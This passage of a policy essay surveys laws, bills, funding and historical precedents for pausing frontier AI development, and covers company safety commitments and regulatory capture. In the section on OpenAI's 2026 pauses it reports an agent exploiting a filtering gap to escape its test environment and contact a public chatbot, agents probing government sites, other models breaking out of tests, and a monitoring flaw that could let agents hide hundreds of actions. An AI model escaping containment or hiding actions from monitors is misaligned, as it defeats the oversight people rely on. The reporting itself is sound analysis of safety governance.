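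The government's best reply is that access does transfer some of the technology, because it makes distillation possible. Anthropic itself has complained of such copying. According to the essay in the Harvard Law Review, however, the rules on releases to foreigners exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. The weights would be much easier to control as an export, but they never left Anthropic's servers, so a rule covering only the weights would not have affected ordinary users.

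An American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, when the case had barely begun. A long pause based on the same powers would face a more determined challenge. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that the Court has left the federal government little room to regulate models with public weights. On free speech, Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing system anyway.

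### A voluntary framework with a threat behind it

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order creating a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, this ruled out "an FDA for AI", an idea then popular in Washington, though the order also called for the kind of benchmark that a compulsory system would need. Just Security adds that the president could not lawfully have created compulsory licensing by executive order without the support of an existing or new statute.

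After 12 June the framework looked less voluntary. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials approved the broad launch about two weeks later. OpenAI said it didn't think such a process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

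The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system and lists things the public still does not know, including which models it covers, who may read it, and whether a company that follows it can still share a model with other governments. The campaign group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

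Conner had made the case at more length in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He describes hypothetical abuses in which a president secretly gives one political party early access to a new model before an election, or holds back a model to help a rival company in which his family has invested. He accepts that a government may need to restrict a model quickly, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with compulsory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

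Kessler defended the improvised approach, saying he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". A letter is faster than a published rule, but secrecy is a particular problem for a pause that other countries are supposed to join, because China would struggle to check whether American companies were following a rule it had not seen.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is at least public. Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this.

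The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves, while Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It does not require a company to delay a model that fails an audit. It has had some effect, since the White House's new Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside auditors.

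### State and European law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first American law written for frontier models. The largest developers must publish a safety plan, follow it, and report serious incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation but can't block a release or stop a training run. The closest it can come to blocking a release is fining a company that releases a dangerous model after promising in its plan to hold it back. But the company writes the plan and can change it.

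New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's.

California may soon go further, as the governor's office published recommendations for compulsory safety standards on 18 November. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* groups them with two federal proposals that would allow emergency shutdowns. It warns that a power to shut down a model is of little use until someone has decided what evidence would trigger it and tested that the shutdown works.

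The EU AI Act is the strongest of the laws in force. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to require the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw it from the EU. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. But the Act regulates what companies sell in Europe, so an American company could withdraw its model from the EU and carry on training the next one in Texas.

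| Law or arrangement | Can it stop a release? | Can it stop training? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls | Yes, if the courts agree | Not directly | Using a model remotely may not be an export |
| White House framework | Only if the company cooperates | No | Unpublished |
| White House Accord | No | No | Not legally binding |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Companies write their own safety plans |
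| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | Not in force until January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | No | Covers only the European market |

### The bills before Congress

The main frontier AI bill in Congress has been the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan introduced in July and has since revised. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, which would let the commerce secretary suspend the development, use or release of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk is a present or impending danger of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The provision would create a clear power over training, which American law now lacks.

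A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, so the secretary could stop a model for 135 days before having to make a new finding that the danger persisted. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The penalty for violating an order would be up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds, which would prevent some repeats of the June letter.

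The bill would be a poor basis for a general pause. The secretary would need evidence about a particular model, so a fear that next year's models might be dangerous wouldn't be enough. The July version also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as SB 1047. The new regulator could raise that threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would cover fewer of the dangerous models as training got more efficient.

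Two stronger bills have since appeared. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them with the revised FRONTIER Act.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Can the government block a dangerous model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does every advanced model need approval before release? | No | Yes | No, but it must meet federal standards |
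| Who tests the models? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Can the government limit the pace of development? | No | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the way the United States regulates aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new design before airlines can carry passengers in it, and can ground the whole fleet afterwards, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. But aviation officials work from decades of crash investigations and detailed engineering standards, while an AI licensing agency would have to write most of its standards as companies waited for its approval. The cabinet-level agency in the Sanders bill would also have to write most of its standards, and under that bill nobody could build advanced AI until it had finished.

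Only the SAFE AI Act deals directly with pacing. Under it, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the small Commerce Department body that tests models, could hold companies to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow or on what they put into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. These powers would be enough for most of the proposals on waiting periods and compute caps. The secretary could issue emergency orders to stop a model almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

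Congress has other drafts. In July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state rules on catastrophic risk. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws. Anthropic has circulated a weaker draft of its own.

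### What regulators have to spend

Legal powers achieve little unless someone can use them well. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, and would also license the independent testers, receive incident reports and keep a public register. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates the position in a single line of its definitions. The summary from Trahan's office mentions no funding for the job.

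Existing bodies are small. Congress has given CAISI about $10 million a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best funded of the government testers, had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU set aside €46.5 million to start its AI Office, which had about 125 staff in 2025, many of whom worked on things other than testing. According to S&P Global, the US export control bureau spends $122 million on enforcement and has asked for $301 million, but that money has to cover everything from chips to machine tools.

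Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion in total, or about $84 million an hour, on data centres and other capital projects in 2026, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

| Public body | Budget | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | about $10 million a year | 7 minutes |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set it up | about 40 minutes |
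| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | about an hour |
| US export enforcement | $122 million a year | about an hour and a half |

The comparison exaggerates the mismatch somewhat, because part of the companies' spending has nothing to do with AI and testing a model costs far less than building one. Still, if the government placed 20 evaluators in each of five companies at $400,000 a person, a plausible cost for people whom AI companies also want to hire, it would pay $40 million a year, or four times CAISI's budget. A government could easily afford this, but CAISI can't on its current budget, so the SAFE AI Act would fail without a much larger appropriation.

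More money would not guarantee more enforcement. The export control bureau added no names to its blacklist between October 2025 and July 2026, its longest gap since 2008, even as it asked for 147% more money. One Republican on the committee asked whether Congress should look at the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement.

### Taxes or fees

The money for an AI regulator could come from general taxation or from AI companies. American drug and nuclear regulators charge the industries they oversee.

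Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to review new medicines since 1992, when Congress introduced the fees in response to complaints about slow approvals. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and companies also pay a yearly fee for each approved product. Fees cover nearly half of the FDA's budget and most of its work on human drugs. In return, the agency promises to finish most reviews by a deadline, usually ten months for an ordinary new drug. With the extra staff the fees paid for, the typical review time fell by roughly half during the 1990s. The agency can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level, so Congress can't simply replace taxpayer funding with fees.

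The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget, a little under $1 billion a year, from the companies it licenses. Companies pay more than $5 million a year for each operating reactor, and applicants seeking approval for a new design pay by the hour, normally at more than $300. Critics say the hourly charge discourages new designs, since applicants pay more the longer the agency takes. In 2024 Congress cut the hourly rate for advanced reactors by about half.

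The nuclear system's annual fee would suit AI better than a fee per application in one respect, because it would keep coming in during a pause. Suppose five companies each released four major models a year and paid $4.7 million per model, about the price of a drug application. The fees would raise $94 million a year, slightly more than Britain spends on its institute. But a pause on new models would cut this income to zero just when the regulator had the most checking to do. An annual fee would also reduce the temptation to let releases go ahead, because a regulator paid per application loses money whenever it tells companies to wait.

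A fee based on spending would grow with the industry. A charge of 0.1% on the four companies' planned capital spending would raise $740 million a year, about three-quarters of the nuclear regulator's budget. A fee based on profit would work less well. The EU charges the largest online platforms up to 0.05% of their worldwide net income to fund their supervision. Under that formula, an AI company that spent $50 billion and made a loss would pay nothing.

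If a handful of companies fund the regulator, its decisions could tilt in their favour. Taxpayer funding avoids this but makes the regulator depend on Congress, which can cut the budget of an agency it dislikes without repealing the law. A mixture seems best, with annual company fees for routine inspection and enough public money to keep the core staff if a large company closes or refuses to pay. Private auditors also depend on the companies, which choose and pay them. The July FRONTIER bill would require congressional auditors to report every year on how independent the testing organisations were.

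### Elections, ballots and the president

By mid-September, 11 AI bills had passed committee in the House, but none had reached a vote of the full chamber (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). November's elections should help, and Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas when Democrats take control of Congress in January. A new law would still need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only one of the three main bills, the SAFE AI Act, has a Republican sponsor.

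Hashim and colleagues' publication, Transformer, commissioned a poll that found voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown. Like the poll showing that most Americans oppose building superintelligence before it is demonstrably safe, it measures stated opinions. It can't show how many people would change their vote over AI, or accept higher prices or slower growth to get a slowdown.

Votes on data centres are better evidence of strong feeling, but about a different subject. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 local measures to restrict data centres, decided by voters in ten states on 3 November. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026), opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Many of them might accept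 the same data centre in the next county. But towns can refuse permission to build, which gives them more legal power over the growth of compute than any federal AI regulator has, and enough refusals would slow that growth for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

Trump has gone back and forth on AI risk and regulation. The Associated Press reported that on 14 September he called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he signed the Accord, and on 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force. In early November, according to Reuters, he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Bloomberg reported that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

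His administration's actions are a better guide than his remarks. It has been willing to stop a model when officials thought it dangerous, but not to accept published rules about when it may do so. Supporters of a pause could therefore get another sudden order like the one in June before they get a law. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would take effect in September 2028, two months before the next presidential election.

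## Pauses that have happened in biology and in AI

Researchers can stop their own work without a new law. Biologists gave up some experiments on recombinant DNA in 1974, and the US government stopped paying for some research on dangerous viruses from 2014 to 2017. OpenAI had paused part of its training by late summer 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said of AI around that time that "We can't pause" because the Chinese wouldn't. All three pauses were much narrower than the ones AI campaigners want. They show that research can sometimes be stopped, but a long and general pause on AI would be much harder.

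### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

By the early 1970s biologists could cut DNA out of one organism, join it to another's and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and infected people, and he postponed the experiment. *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) also mentions larger fears of new kinds of plague, changes to human evolution and irreversible damage to the environment.

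In April 1974 Berg met seven other scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to write an open letter, which *Science* published on 26 July. Its 11 signatories included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had worked out the main method of cloning genes. According to *Trust in Science*, they asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One was making plasmids (small loops of DNA that copy themselves inside bacteria) that carried genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins. The other was joining DNA from tumour-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in this way. The signatories also wrote that plans to join ordinary animal DNA to plasmids should "not be undertaken lightly", according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Other research in molecular biology continued.

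*Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how two of the letter's signers announced its contents at meetings in Belgium and New York in May and June, before it was published. Twelve researchers from Western Europe and Israel then wrote to the European Molecular Biology Organization to ask for safety advice and special laboratories for risky work.

Many scientists protested, but the moratorium was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. No one inspected laboratories to confirm this, but few could do the experiments, the people in them knew each other, and publishing a forbidden result would have revealed the violation. This is decent evidence that university scientists complied, but it is not evidence about secret work. In the same period the Soviet government was setting up Biopreparat,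 a hidden programme that applied the new genetics to weapons. Its laboratories were probably too new to have done the deferred experiments in 1974, but Western scientists would not have known if they had.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and journalists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, but not the most dangerous experiments. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for some work scientists had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded. It began relaxing them a few years later as the feared hazards failed to appear.

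Some critics think this shows that the moratorium was unnecessary. James Watson, who signed the letter, later said he regretted it. Others complained that the scientists had settled a public question among themselves and had kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The moratorium did achieve its stated purpose of giving scientists time to assess the risks before going further. Even if it was unnecessary, the seven-month delay did little harm to a field that went on to transform medicine.

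### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations to watch for in nature. Critics feared that the altered viruses would escape and start a pandemic. Experiments that give a virus new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including both team leaders, agreed to pause this kind of work on H5N1 for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

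The US government stepped in two years later, after accidents in its own laboratories that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax and had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Someone also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. On 17 October 2014 the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or better at spreading among mammals through the air. It asked scientists who were already funded to stop such experiments voluntarily.

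Virologists were divided about this pause, but it didn't need their agreement because the government funded the research. Francis Collins, the head of NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects and that his agency had let ten of them resume, five on flu and five on MERS. Some of the MERS researchers only wanted to adapt the virus to mice to test treatments. The exemptions made the pause less harmful to useful research, but nearly half of the stopped projects were running again before it ended.

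NIH knew which projects it was funding, but it relied on scientists to report what happened in them. In 2016 it decided that the pause did not cover a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology on bat coronaviruses. NIH told EcoHealth to report at once if any of the altered viruses grew much faster than the originals. In 2021 NIH said that mice infected with one altered virus had become sicker and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. NIH also said the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one behind Covid-19 to have caused the pandemic. The pause did not cover research funded privately or by other governments.

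The federal pause on funding gain-of-function research lasted three years and two months, far longer than the biologists' moratorium of 1974. Meanwhile, the government commissioned a risk assessment of about 1,000 pages and took advice from the National Academies and a biosecurity board. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and set up a panel to review the riskiest proposals before funding them. The panel worked in private and reviewed only a few projects in its first five years. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist and a leading critic of the research, called the new system a small step forward. He thought the experiments had added modestly to knowledge and done almost nothing to prepare for a pandemic. The pause did not settle the argument, and in May 2025 an executive order again suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

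### What made stopping easier in biology

Public money paid for most of the work in both cases. NIH could stop a project by writing to the laboratory, and a scientist who ignored the letter risked losing every grant. No American agency has that power over AI companies, which raise their money from investors and customers.

There was also little profit at stake in 1974. Stanford applied for a patent on Boyer and Cohen's method that November, during the moratorium, but Boyer did not co-found Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, until 1976. Restraint began to weaken once labs were competing. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing Harvard to clone the insulin gene, used a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. The group destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, but the public learned of the breach only months later,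 from a journalist at *Science*.

The scientists of 1974 also lost very little by waiting, because they had plenty of other experiments to do. An AI company that stops training still has to pay for its chips, though it can use some of them to serve customers. And biologists need to publish, whereas an AI company can keep a new method secret and profit from it for years.

One advantage that carries over from biology to AI is that there are few people to persuade or watch, because only a few companies can afford to train frontier models and they buy their chips from even fewer suppliers. It also helped in 1974 that the people asking for restraint were the ones who would have done the experiments. Most of the people who called for an AI pause in 2023 were not in charge of any work it would have stopped. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter were much closer to the work, but they asked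 only for the means to slow down.

### The six months after the 2023 letter

The six months that the Future of Life Institute had asked for ended in September 2023. No leading AI company had announced a pause, and no government had imposed one. Google said in May it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI in July.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the *Guardian* that September that many executives had privately wanted to pause but that competition kept any of them from stopping alone. He still thought the letter had done more good than he had expected, because the US Senate was holding hearings on AI and Britain was organising a summit on its risks. On the letter's first anniversary, his colleague Anthony Aguirre wrote that the companies had admitted the dangers and then, if anything, sped up.

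Tegmark's explanation fits the incentives described by the race models, but it depends on what executives told him in private, and an executive risks nothing by blaming competition. The letter also lacked three things that the biologists had in 1974: a clear limit, a planned conference to decide what came next, and the agreement of the people who ran the laboratories. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. Outsiders could not check this, but if it was true, OpenAI may have met part of the letter's demand without changing its plans.

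### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

Three years later OpenAI did stop some of its work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), from 18 August, gives two reasons. One was the attack on Hugging Face in July. The other was evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. (OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*.)

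Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code and then reviewed the jobs one at a time. Separately, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August, though smaller training runs continued. OpenAI released Astra within weeks. Forlini reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety, and that work on customer products continued.

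The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the two-week pause did. Monitoring adds about 20% to the compute that the monitored work uses. If monitoring raises a top-level alarm and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

They soon used the new system. On 20 September an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in its test environment's filtering and used it to contact a public chatbot, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The alarm went off within 15 minutes and reached human reviewers three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its newest models, testing them and running them with tools. ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid services for developers continued as usual. OpenAI said it would abandon the training run in which the agent had escaped and start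 a new one, even though the old run already penalised escapes.

Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) links the pause to incidents on federal websites that OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. But Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), like the Chinese report, attributes it to the escape. OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again. It then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their test environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October, six days after announcing the pause. It did not tell the public until 23 October.

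| Pause | What stopped | How long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Two types of experiment | 7 months | Other scientists, informally |
| Gain-of-function, 2014–17 | 21 federally funded projects, ten of which later resumed | 3 years and 2 months | NIH, through its grants |
| Future of Life Institute letter, 2023 | Nothing | – | Nobody |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Some reinforcement learning and research jobs | 2 weeks; longer for some work | OpenAI |
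| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its newest models | 6 days from the announcement | OpenAI |

No outside body is known to have confirmed that either of OpenAI's pauses took place as described. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had reviewed some of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. According to Reuters, they found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected the safeguards in use, but they had not verified this by late October. Governments could not check the pauses either. Parekh, summarising a *New York Times* report, notes that the EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before release, which left it unclear whether the Act covered the Hugging Face attack.

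OpenAI signed up four outside assessors on 16 November, after both pauses had ended. One of them was sending a team of six to spend four months examining OpenAI's training, testing and internal use of models. The team may publicly describe the limits on its work, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the access still falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised in September. But outsiders will for the first time be well placed to see whether OpenAI pauses again during those four months.

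There is little sign that OpenAI's rivals slowed down in response to its pauses. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, froze some of its training environments and paused non-essential training. Anthropic did so after its own models had broken out of tests, so this is not evidence that one company's pause leads to another's. OpenAI did not make its pauses conditional on other companies pausing. A company can evidently stop for a week or two without falling behind its rivals.

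The US government did not join in. According to Condon, Trump told reporters on the day OpenAI announced its September pause, or shortly before, that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

### What companies had promised

OpenAI's summer pause came partly from a promise it had already made. Anthropic published the first safety policy of this kind in September 2023, promising to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. OpenAI followed that December with a policy of developing a model further only if the risk remaining after safeguards was below "critical". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Google, Meta and xAI, promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that they would set themselves.

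Then the promises became more conditional. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, still required safeguards during the development of any model at the Critical level, whether or not the company planned to release it. But the revision added that OpenAI might relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more careful than the rival.

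Anthropic went further in February 2026 and dropped its promise to stop on its own. Kaplan told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pushed ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It would also publish regular risk reports. This is a large retreat from the 2023 policy, which had no exception for a company that was behind, though a promise has little value if the company expects to break it.

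The Astra case is the best evidence that such a promise can change what a company does. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its policy required. OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level, so it acted before it was certain. However, OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged whether Astra might have reached it, and decided which safeguards were good enough to continue. Under the policy, an internal group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders can reject them, and a board committee oversees the decision.

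Anthropic has crossed one of its policy's thresholds without stopping. The threshold is AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a stock market filing of 10 November in which the company said it had reached this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and the speed of its research, not on its current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the report is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

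Declaring the threshold met before any model had clearly reached it was the cautious choice, but it did not oblige Anthropic to stop, because the company had given up its promise to stop in February. Mowshowitz (2026) had concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, based on the original October filing, that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. Anthropic's later six-week training delay did not depend on its rivals and went slightly beyond what it had promised.

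## How regulation comes to serve the companies it regulates

A company can't drop a law the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, but it can help write the law. People who warn about regulatory capture in AI usually mean that the biggest companies will use safety rules to keep out competitors. Companies can also keep regulation weak or stop it from passing, and most of the evidence about AI so far concerns weak rules.

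### Why a few companies can outweigh the public

The Chicago economist George Stigler (1971) argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it mainly benefits them. Companies can't force people to do things, so they try to get governments to use that power on their behalf. As Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, Stigler thought companies wanted four things from government: subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules on rival or related products, and fixed prices. They usually preferred limits on competitors to subsidies, because newcomers can claim a share of a subsidy.

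The theory is that companies have more reason than their customers to pay attention to regulation. Suppose a rule raises prices by $10 a year for 10 million customers, and five companies share the extra $100 million equally. Each company gains $20 million a year, which would pay for a lot of lobbyists and campaign donations. Each customer loses $10 a year, which is less than the value of the time it would take to find out about the rule.

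Stigler's evidence was thin. In the 1930s, American states where railways carried freight over short distances, and so competed most with lorries, tended to set tighter limits on lorries' weight. Stigler took this as a sign of the railways' influence. But Carrigan and Coglianese point out that states with long rail hauls may have had fewer people, and heavy lorries are less dangerous on empty roads. Within about ten years of Stigler's paper, the US government had also deregulated airlines, trucking and natural gas, which is hard to explain if industries control their regulators. By then the economist Sam Peltzman had revised the theory so that regulators balance the support of several groups and no industry gets everything it wants.

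This reasoning predicts that AI safety rules are more likely to be weak than heavy, because a handful of developers would bear most of the immediate cost of a pause, while everyone on Earth would share the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations, expecting to teach the regulators some economics. Many already knew it, and some industry representatives were afraid that he would get rid of costly rules. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them too because their legal competitors have to close. A politician can then help the bootleggers while appearing to serve only the public.

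Yandle also noticed that regulators like simple rules that apply to everybody, even when they cost industry more than necessary, because such rules are easier to enforce and leave regulators fewer decisions to get wrong. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is such a rule, so officials would have reasons to like it even if no company had lobbied for it.

In 1999, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory". It helps explain how a rule wins support, but it can't be used to judge whether the rule works. Bootleggers profit when bars close on Sundays, but their profits don't show whether the closures reduce drunkenness. Someone who learns that an AI company backs a safety law still has to ask whether the law would make AI safer.

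### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that people diagnose capture far too easily, often as a reason to abolish a regulator. Their main example is a letter from 1892. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that had created a commission to regulate railways. Olney wrote that the commission would become more inclined to take the "railroad view of things" as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that railways captured the commission, but it is only a prediction by a man with an interest in the matter.

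Carpenter and Moss also criticise an economist who inferred capture from large textile companies dropping their opposition to a cotton dust rule once they had complied with it. The companies may have wanted to keep the rule as a barrier to newcomers, but rules also survive because Congress finds it hard to change anything, or because the public likes them.

*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in New Rambler Review, quotes a definition of capture as regulation that is repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, anyone alleging capture has to show that the rules moved away from the public interest, that the industry intended this, and that its efforts had an effect. An article in ProMarket points out that a wasteful rule is not enough to show capture, since officials can write bad rules without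 industry influence.

### Airlines and meat

The US Civil Aeronautics Board comes close to meeting this standard. From 1938 to 1978 it decided which airlines could fly between states and what they could charge. According to the Cato Institute, existing airlines supported its creation, and one executive told Congress that they wanted protection from "destructive competition". The Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*, written while the system was still in force, reports that 79 airlines had applied since 1950 for the certificate needed to fly major interstate routes, and that the board had never given one to a new domestic airline. Jordan's *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency* (1975) concluded that the board let airlines charge as much as 50% to 100% more than they could have without it.

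The airlines did not keep all the extra money. The Richmond Fed calls this a case of capture, but notes that the rules encouraged airlines to overinvest, which raised their costs, and that profitable routes subsidised flights to small cities. Those flights benefited the public, but providing them did not require keeping out every new major airline for forty years.

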